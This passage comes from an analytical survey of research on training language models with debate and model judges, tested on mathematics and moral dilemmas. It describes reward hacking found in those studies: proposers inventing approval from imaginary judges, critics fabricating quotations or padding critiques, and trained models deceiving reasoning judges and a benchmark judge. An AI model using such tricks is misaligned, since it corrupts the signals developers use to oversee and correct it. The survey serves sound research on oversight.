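*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first training runs in which better debaters made a model judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, with one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge depended on the passages they quoted.

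The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was overconfident. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues retrained it on verdicts that people had given in earlier debate experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. They then froze the judge and used its confidence as the reward. This is closer to the 2018 plan of fitting a judge to human verdicts than giving written instructions to an off-the-shelf judge would be.

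Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant didn't raise it. By the end of training, the debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as they had at the start. Across all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% with debates. Most of the benefit seems to have come from showing the judge both cases, and little from having the debaters answer each other.

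In the insurance debate, the judge would know everything the debaters know, so quotations from a hidden text couldn't help it. Arnesen and colleagues ran another check that is more useful for moral questions. They tested whether an untrained GPT-4o agreed with their judge about which versions of the debaters and consultants were strongest. The win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. This check doesn't require known answers, but it would miss a bias that both judges share.

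Calibration needs a different meaning on a contested question. A developer could ask for a judge that is 55% confident in reporting the friend when 55 out of 100 people who have read the same debate favour reporting. Someone would have to collect those verdicts, then collect new ones as the debaters' style changed.

### Training without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues trained a much more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on harder problems. These were similar to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of them by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run. The researchers trained on half the problems, tested on the other half, and used the answer key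 only to measure the results.

For comparison, they first trained a proposer with no opponent. The judge read each solution and voted on whether its final answer was correct. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems rose and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily.

The proposer had learned to sound authoritative, skip difficult steps and sometimes declare the problem flawed. It also wrote imaginary comments from the judge or a critic approving of its work. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it tended to repeat the proposer's steps instead of testing them.

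One problem concerned a secretary who receives nine numbered letters during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task was to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. Each of letters 1 to 7 is then either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the correct total is 704. The proposer followed its wrong answer with several paragraphs in which an invented critic said it "can't find flaws" and an invented judge found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

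A trick like this works on almost any problem. Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer rewarded according to the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge, and the difference between the two gaps grew when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. Their explanation is that a judge's errors are similar from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This is discouraging for moral training. If a debater learns from the insurance claim dilemma that imaginary approval wins votes, it can use that trick on any other dilemma, while what it learns about insurance fraud will help with very few.

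Two simpler remedies failed. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, hoping that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The proposer hacked the judge even faster, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Asking the proposer for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy fall faster after the peak.

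### What the critic changed

In the debate runs, a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted. The table gives the highest accuracy the proposer reached on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. The comparison rests on three runs without an opponent, four with a critic and one with the answer key. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

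More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. The judge's MCC also held up much longer than it did without an opponent. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak would be valuable even if that peak were no higher than another method's.

The proposer no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic conceded often at first but hardly ever later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. In one debate, the proposer had found both correct values of an unknown, and the critic accused it of mishandling a special case. Because the judge could do the algebra, it was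 able to check the work and reject the complaint, as the designers of debate hope a judge will.

Instructions made little difference to the trained critic. In most runs, its prompt called it an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions. A different prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, because both received more reward when the proposer lost. A prompt that asked moral debaters to argue fairly would probably have as little effect if unfair arguments received more reward.

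The reward could also override a bad instruction. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give convincing wrong answers, but training still raised their accuracy to about the usual peak. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. With a weaker judge, however, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting its claims. The reward corrected the proposers because correct answers won more often, but on a contested question, the judge's own leaning would decide which answers win more often.

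### Word limits on the critic

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed, as expected in theory when only the critic can pad its arguments.

The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words in separate runs. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits prevented the collapse, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Limits much above 150 words may therefore not be safe with this judge.

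Kenton and colleagues worry that a tight length limit also stops honest critics from explaining subtle errors, so the judge may accept a flawed solution. More space might not be enough, because a critic that recognises a mistake can still have trouble convincing the judge. In a separate experiment, they trained a critic with the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to tell whether solutions were correct reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the frozen judge of the truth. The researchers think the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy.

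A word limit may do more damage in a moral debate than in a mathematical one, where a critic can often point out an algebraic error in one sentence. If a proposer advises pressing the friend in private to repay the insurer, the best objection might be that this makes me responsible for policing him, that he could agree and then delay for months, and that I would find it harder to report him later. A critic could state all this in 150 words but would have little room to show why these points outweigh the harm to the friend's career. A vivid sentence about honest customers paying for his phone would easily fit, so a tight limit may well reward slogans even though it removes the advantage of padding.

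### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

To test whether a longer debate could make up for a poor judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than fifty words, so it could seldom solve a problem by itself. The proposer trained alone now hacked the judge quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critic alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a reply, apparently because its verdicts were already reliable.

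The debates were worse than one would expect from these numbers. The critic made up quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. The proposer answered in bold type and capital letters and accused the critic in turn. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both. Kenton and colleagues call this only a tentative reason for optimism.

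False quotations are easy to refute in a reply, on moral questions as much as in mathematics. If B says A argued that the friend should go to prison, A can deny it and the judge can check the transcript. Loaded descriptions are harder to refute. If B calls the friend's false claim "a slip under stress" and A calls it "theft", the judge can't tell from the transcript which description is right.

### Better answers from a worse judge

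Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent project of similar design, which found that the critic made the judge worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B arguing about easier mathematics problems, and one of the judges was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's answers became more accurate over training, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, after the proposer could no longer reply.

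The answers could improve while the judge got worse because the update compares versions of an answer with one another. The proposer only needs correct versions to get more reward than wrong ones on average, even if most of them lose. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives it an MCC of 0.61. The critic then learns to persuade the judge to reject most answers, so the judge accepts only 15% of correct ones and 3% of wrong ones. The MCC drops to 0.21, but the average reward for a correct answer is still 0.12 higher than for a wrong one, so the update still favours correct answers, though with a weaker signal. If the critic got both acceptance rates down to zero, the signal would vanish, which is presumably close to what happened in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits.

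The two projects also differed in ways that could account for their results. In the concurrent project, each turn could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, which gave the critic far more room than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues point out that its debaters could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the researchers had to handicap them by cutting their reasoning short. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the proposer learning to work within that restriction. The published curves also come from a single random seed. The results are compatible, and both suggest that an off-the-shelf critic trained to win will hack the judge if it has the space.

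A harsh critic would be a bigger problem on moral questions than in mathematics, where the proposer can still learn from a judge that rejects almost everything, as long as the judge accepts correct answers slightly more often than incorrect ones. In the insurance debate, the judge might instead accept evasive answers slightly more often, such as advice to think carefully and consult someone, because they give the critic little to attack.

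### Whether the critic needs training

If training makes critics dishonest, developers might prefer to leave the critic as it is and train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested something close to this in 2026 without training any weights. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker model scored every combination. They then selected the answers that scored well. In *best-of-n* selection, one draws *n* answers at random from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of ending up with the answer ranked *r*th from the bottom in a pool of *N* is

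(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 answers and *n* = 10, the top answer is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. Raising *n* therefore simulates stronger training, and the researchers can raise it separately for the proposer and the critic.

On programming problems, selecting answers more strongly for their ability to convince a judge that saw no critiques made them win more often but made them less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critique to each answer reversed the decline in accuracy. Using the most damaging critiques instead made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs. A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, which reduces noise, and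 little came from picking the harshest ones.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than having no opponent, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection, which picks among answers a model already writes, so the proposer couldn't learn a trick that beats a fixed critic on every question. They acknowledge this limitation, and with 28 questions they couldn't have detected a small benefit from a better critic. For a long training run, Kenton and colleagues' evidence should count for more because it comes from actual training.

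One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a critique can win even when part of its argument is wrong. The question asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network, and the proposer offered a wrong formula. An unsuccessful critique tested the formula on a few small cases and concluded that it fitted them. The successful critique took the case of two points, each joined only to the starting point, and stated that the true value was 4 while the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate of the proposer's chance of winning was 59% after the unsuccessful critique and zero after the successful one. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one of the points, the second returns to the start, and reaching the other point takes three more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula failed but gave the wrong value, an error the judge wouldn't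 have detected because it had to answer in a single word.

### When a weak judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied untrained critics that could agree or disagree with a proposer on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The table compares debate with a proposer arguing alone. Its last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

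| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairs, it's hard to separate these conditions from general ability. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt cut it to 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pair.

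Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the proposer to repeat it. Further speeches did not help, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to verdicts on existing answers, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge suggests that a reply can still help during training.

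Before training, a developer could test whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In a moral debate, the developer can run only part of this test. They can see whether the judge checks B's claim that a fraud record would cost the friend his job, because that claim is factual. But there is no answer key to show whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong moral answers. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to tasks that no program can check.

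### Judges that keep learning

Training the judge during the debates is another possible defence, since a judge that learns from its errors should be harder to exploit. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests a protocol in which a *prover* splits its answer into smaller claims and the judging model, called the *estimator*, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it predicts is most wrong and splits that claim further, until the claims are simple enough for a stronger model to check. The protocol was designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error where its opponent would need too much work to find it.

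After each round, the estimator's penalty for a claim was (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if false. Giving a false claim a probability of 0.9 results in a penalty of 0.81, while giving it 0.6 results in 0.36, so the estimator does better when it reports its uncertainty honestly. In theory, a prover shouldn't be able to gain from making false claims to a calibrated estimator, but the trained models settled on uninformative arguments or on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

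Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what models learn, and argue that small scale isn't the only cause. The latter claim is hard to establish from their set-up, because both players began as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The study is a fair warning that a good theorem doesn't guarantee good training, but larger models might do better under the same rules.

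A 2026 update of the original pixel experiment compared frozen and continually trained judges more directly. The judge was again an image classifier that saw 4 of a picture's 36 squares. With a frozen judge, a lone agent choosing the squares named the right class less often as its search became more powerful, on all six sets of images. With an opponent choosing half of the squares, accuracy stayed about level. But it hardly exceeded what a lone agent achieved by choosing squares at random, so the opponent mostly kept accuracy from falling.

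The researchers then trained the judge after every game on the true class of the picture. The lone agent stopped gaining from the judge's mistakes, and debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy. An opponent may therefore help mainly by protecting a judge that can't learn. However, classifying pictures of digits is very different from judging arguments, and the agents searched for the best move instead of learning to persuade.

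The judge could keep learning only because every picture had a label. For the insurance claim, the label would have to be a human verdict, and the developer would need a steady supply of new ones. Retraining on them would correct biases specific to the judge, but not those it shares with the people who give the verdicts.

### What carries over to ethics

Kenton and colleagues don't assume their results hold outside mathematics. They warn that in subjective domains, which lack an "objective truth anchor", judges may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible, persuasive or flattering. Their runs give this warning some support, because a proposer without an opponent learned to fool the judge even though the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems unaided.

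Critics may also win in a different way on moral questions. In mathematics, a complaint about a skipped step can be settled by seeing whether the proposer can supply the step. But every moral argument leaves something out. If A argues that I should report the friend because other customers bear the cost, B can object that A hasn't shown that this cost outweighs loyalty, and can object similarly to any answer A gives. Complaints of this kind rarely won a majority in mathematics, but they might win regularly on moral questions because the judge can't check them by reworking the algebra.

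The developers respond to the problem of a dishonest critic by saying that only the proposer's first answer matters. This is a good response in mathematics, because the critic's fabrications make no difference to a user who gets the right number, and anyone who doubts the number can check it. But even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues measured only whether the final answer was correct, so a proposer could have reached some of its correct answers by faulty reasoning.

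The answer is weaker when people rely on the arguments. Someone who asks whether to report a friend can't look up whether "yes" is right, and has to decide by considering the reasons. A proposer trained against a critic that lies will learn to give the reasons that best persuade this judge despite the lies, and these may not be the ones that would help the person decide. Some developers may also want to show users the whole debate. The critic's honesty then matters directly, but nothing in its reward encourages it to be honest.

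Using one model for both roles, as Google DeepMind did in its runs, creates a further difficulty. The weights that learn to invent quotations under the critic's prompt also give advice under the proposer's prompt. Kenton and colleagues mention that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate weights would double the memory needed. In mathematics, accuracy held up despite the critic's bluffing, but accuracy wouldn't show whether the proposer had become more likely to invent a statistic about insurance fraud.

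For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest in their post that researchers could train against a weak judge and use a stronger model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the truth. This would expose tricks that fool only the weak judge. For example, imaginary approval from a critic might raise A's win rate with the weak judge but not with the strong one, much as reward and accuracy separated in mathematics. But if both models lean towards reporting the friend, a proposer that learned to recommend reporting would win more often with both, and the comparison would not expose the problem.

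## Training by a model judge where no answer can be checked

The experiment closest to debate training on ethical questions is a tournament that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind. They trained a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, to write better arguments about moral dilemmas, and had the same model judge which arguments were better. They hoped that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well.

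### Eight answers and 56 verdicts

The dilemmas come from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found 185 conflicts in these books and translated each into formal logic, as a situation and two duties. A logic program then checked that someone in the situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. Without this check, a model might have earned its reward by recommending an easy compromise every time. But the logic treats both duties as absolute and can't express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, so the judge has to decide which duty matters more.

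The model argued each dilemma under five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), for a total of 780 prompts. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, reasoning privately before each one. It then judged each of the 28 possible pairs of answers in both orders, giving 56 verdicts per prompt. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The judging instructions listed 15 aspects of a good argument, such as relevant premises and an appropriate tone, but only the overall verdict counted towards the reward.

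The researchers turned the wins, losses and ties into a strength score *s* for each answer, using a formula for the chance that answer *i* beats answer *j*:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + ν exp(*s*ⱼ))

The constant ν is greater than 1, which leaves room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%. The reward is the strength score minus a length penalty:

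*r*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − 0.3 × (*L*ᵢ − mean of *L*) / (standard deviation of *L*)

*L*ᵢ is the length of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover the eight answers to that prompt. Suppose they average 800 words with a standard deviation of 100. An answer of 900 words loses 0.3, and one of 700 words gains 0.3. The update compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. It also changes the judge, because the judge and the author share weights. The researchers applied the update only to the words of the answers, not to the private reasoning.

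### How good the judge was

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. On pairs where the judge gave the same verdict after the arguments were swapped, it agreed with the crowdworkers 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93.3% when the crowdworkers strongly preferred one argument, but only 55.0%, little better than chance, when their ratings were close. Eight answers by one model to the same prompt are probably more like the close pairs.

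A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters did little better on the close pairs, at 57.1%. Its main advantage was stability, as it left 10.7% of all pairs unresolved through flips or ties, compared with 33.5% for the small judge. A larger judge would therefore have given clearer rewards in the tournament, but probably not much more accurate ones.

The crowdworkers rated how good each argument was but weren't asked which side was right, so their ratings can't show whether the judge's moral leanings match anyone's.

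### More "must" and fewer concessions

The researchers compared the model's answers from its first and second passes through the prompts. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the framework, and the judge rewarded these words more than any other feature of style. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. In its first answer to one prompt, the model wrote that a person has dignity because people are rational agents. In its second, it wrote that we must move beyond sentimentality and turn to the Categorical Imperative, Kant's basic moral rule.

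In the argument over the friend's insurance claim, this would be like going from "I should report him because other customers bear the cost, though he may lose his job" to "I must report him. Other customers must not pay for his lie." The second version is firmer and leaves out the reason against reporting him. That omission matters to anyone using the argument to decide a contested question.

The change was mostly in tone. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under four of the five frameworks, so the model hadn't simply become dogmatic. Its arguments didn't shift to a single moral theory either, and it used fewer Kantian terms even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument.

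The judge's preferences seem to have caused much of the change. Features that the judge rewarded more tended to become more common, with a correlation of 0.61. A separate run on invented dilemmas produced nearly the same style, which rules out nineteenth-century prose as the main cause. A few features, such as bullet points, spread even though the judge did not reward them.

This isn't enough to establish judge hacking, because people might prefer the firmer arguments too. No person rated any of the trained model's arguments.

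On the crowdworkers' pairs, the judge's overall verdict had matched its verdict on rhetoric most often, which gave the researchers reason to fear that training would reward style over substance. On the model's own answers, however, the overall reward followed rhetoric least. It mainly followed the judge's verdict on dialectic, which covers how well an argument helps to resolve the issue and answers likely objections. This is somewhat reassuring, but it means that the test on human writing was a misleading guide to what the judge would reward in training.

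### Why the answers grew

The average answer grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. Within each group of eight answers, the judge clearly favoured the longer ones, but the penalty removed almost all of length's effect on the reward.

But the penalty compares each answer only with the other seven. If all eight answers in the example above grow by 300 words, their average rises to 1,100 words but the standard deviation stays at 100, so no penalty changes. The formula can't restrain growth that the whole group shares, though a fixed word limit, like the one on critics in the mathematics runs, would.

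De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the rewarded style made the answers longer, since answers with more of the rewarded phrases tended to be longer. Exempting the private reasoning from the update probably contributed, because training could then directly improve only the answer. With the exemption, the private reasoning shrank from 392 words to 265. In a run without it, the reasoning grew by 47% and the answers by only 17%.

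### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside the tournament.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Advice accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
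| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show a more decisive model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call its steadiness under reordering *consistency*. The model didn't improve on *validity*, which they define as whether a judgment holds up against the user's assumptions and matches a reference answer where one exists.

For the third row, the model read posts asking for advice about a conflict, once from each person's point of view. If my friend and I each describe our quarrel over the insurance claim, and the model tells both of us that we are in the right, at least one answer is wrong. Researchers can count such cases without deciding who was right, and training hardly reduced them.

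Accepting the framing means answering a question without challenging the user's assumptions. Someone who asks "How do I stay loyal to my friend without getting into trouble?" assumes that loyalty requires silence, and a good adviser might question that.

The evidence that judgment got worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve. The trained and untrained models rated whether their own answers accepted the user's framing. When the larger Gemma model rated the same answers, the share that accepted it rose from 54.3% before training to 58.6% afterwards. Both sets of ratings show a rise, but at very different levels. The fall in scores on fables is statistically clear, but choosing a fable's moral from five options seems closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what someone ought to do.

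The best argument for separating consistency from validity is that a model can become more consistent without any training. When the researchers put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, even randomly chosen ones cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order to 4.3%, lower than training did. With the same kind of random examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of the advice posts. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of moral judgment, since four arbitrary examples can produce it.

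Unlike training, carefully chosen examples lowered the rate of siding with the storyteller, to 26.8%, but the model still accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

Even the consistency didn't carry over to judging. When the trained model judged the crowdworkers' pairs again, its verdicts flipped on 38.5% of them, up from 29.9%, although it was about as accurate as before on the pairs it resolved. A developer who trains the judge alongside the debaters could therefore end up with a less stable judge, and wouldn't notice by testing only how consistently the model answers moral questions.

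De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues offer an explanation for why firmness and pliability occur together. A model rewarded for reaching verdicts has to base them on premises, and the premises easiest to use are the ones in the question. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

### What the tournament can't show

The eight answers in the tournament never reply to one another, so the results don't show whether a debater would learn to make concessions. In a debate, B could point out that A's firm case for reporting never mentions the friend's job, and A might then do better by conceding the point in advance. Or A might learn to concede nothing, because B would quote any concession against it.

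The answers to a prompt shared a framework but could recommend different actions. The researchers measured 101 features of the text, mainly its language and layout, but not which of the two duties took priority. Training may therefore also have moved the model towards the actions it already tended to recommend, as would happen with a proposer that chooses its own answer.

The judge was the model being trained, so it changed throughout, whereas debate training usually uses a frozen judge. Because no run used a frozen judge, the preference for "must" could come from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general. The researchers also ran each of the three set-ups only once. Their error margins cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so a repeat could differ by more than those margins suggest.

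### Other training on moral questions

Three other 2026 projects used a model's verdicts as a reward for moral reasoning. None reports human ratings of what the trained models wrote.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained language models on MoReBench, the benchmark for which philosophers listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. The reward was the weighted share of desirable points that an answer included, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. Using GPT-5 as the judge would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The small judge matched 87% of GPT-5's verdicts on everyday dilemmas and 69% when the task was to reason within a particular moral theory. With the most effective training method, a Qwen model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 on the everyday dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on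 the moral-theory task.

The high-scoring answers were also very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must choose between praising a poor dress and losing career opportunities. Six answers from three training methods all analysed the situation, listed pros and cons, and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning has fewer distinct high-reward answers than mathematics and doesn't need training methods that preserve variety. They limit this conclusion to the current way of building the reward. The similarity could come from the checklists and the judge, since people who disagree about a dilemma don't usually all reach the same compromise. For the insurance claim, the equivalent would be "talk to him first, and report him if he won't repay". That may be good advice, but a proposer that gives it because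 compromises score well hasn't weighed the reasons for and against reporting him.

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) came closer to debate because its models replied to each other. Two copies of a model took opposing outlooks, such as following protocol and improvising, and discussed a dilemma for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed on a plan, then scored a summary of it from 0 to 5 for how far the plan advanced "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they didn't agree, the reward was zero.

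Agreement rose from about 91% of discussions to 97%, and came sooner. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 63% of the comparisons where its verdict stayed the same when their order was swapped. But Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model advised guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, and the evaluating model praised this as a realistic synthesis. The advice leaves open what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is the hard part of the dilemma. An opponent rewarded for winning would have had a strong incentive to raise that problem.

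Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The reward combined the payoff from the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the moral reasoning behind each move. After training, the largest model's accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgments, fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Accuracy also ended at 66.5% in a comparison run that rewarded moral moves directly, without scoring the reasoning, so the judge may not have caused the drop. In a smaller model, accuracy rose slightly under both rewards.

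Singh's warnings about the method are more useful here than the scores. Nobody had compared the judge's scores with human moral judgments, so the model could drift towards Claude's moral views without anyone being able to tell. It could also learn to sound moral, for instance by naming ethical theories, without making different choices.

### Judges that reason before they score

A better judge might reduce these problems. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring with judges that give a score at once. The tasks were general chatbot requests, most of which have no single correct answer. Liu and colleagues treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, used these judges to train language models, and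 then checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

Every judge that scored without reasoning led to judge hacking. The trained models' scores from the training judge approached the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Using a larger judge delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

When models were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that some of the models had learned to deceive the judge. The deception also worked on gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, which judges a widely used public benchmark. One small Llama model used it to beat the benchmark's reference model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the deception didn't help.

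Testing the judges before training would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But training against the 14-billion-parameter judge led to hacking that gpt-oss-120b detected, while training against the 4-billion-parameter judge led to deception that gpt-oss-120b did not detect.

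The reasoning judges had learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the trained models still hacked the judge, but gpt-oss-120b exposed the hacking. The small judges may have copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

These results apply directly to the proposal by Kenton and colleagues to train debaters against a weak judge and use a stronger judge's verdicts in place of known correct answers. If both judges give higher scores as training proceeds, the debaters may be arguing better or may have found a trick that fools both judges, and someone has to read the debates to find out which.

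### Checking one model judge with another

OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a judge from another company might have caught the deception. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics, using an answer key hidden from the judge. A small Qwen model generated answers, judged them itself, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and the gap was much smaller when the model could reason normally.

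Judges not used in the training also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after it. A Llama judge accepted 48% before training and 57% after, while a Gemma judge accepted 76% before and 92% after. A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree before accepting an answer still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

Making the judge write down its own solution before using the answer in front of it cut the share of wrong answers it accepted in one set from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method suits mathematics, where a judge that solves a problem correctly can reject any answer that differs from its own. It would do harm on a moral question. A judge that first decided that someone should report a friend, and then accepted only arguments that agreed, would reward debaters for sharing its opinion, and nothing they wrote could change its verdict.

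Two studies measure how much a panel of judges adds. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

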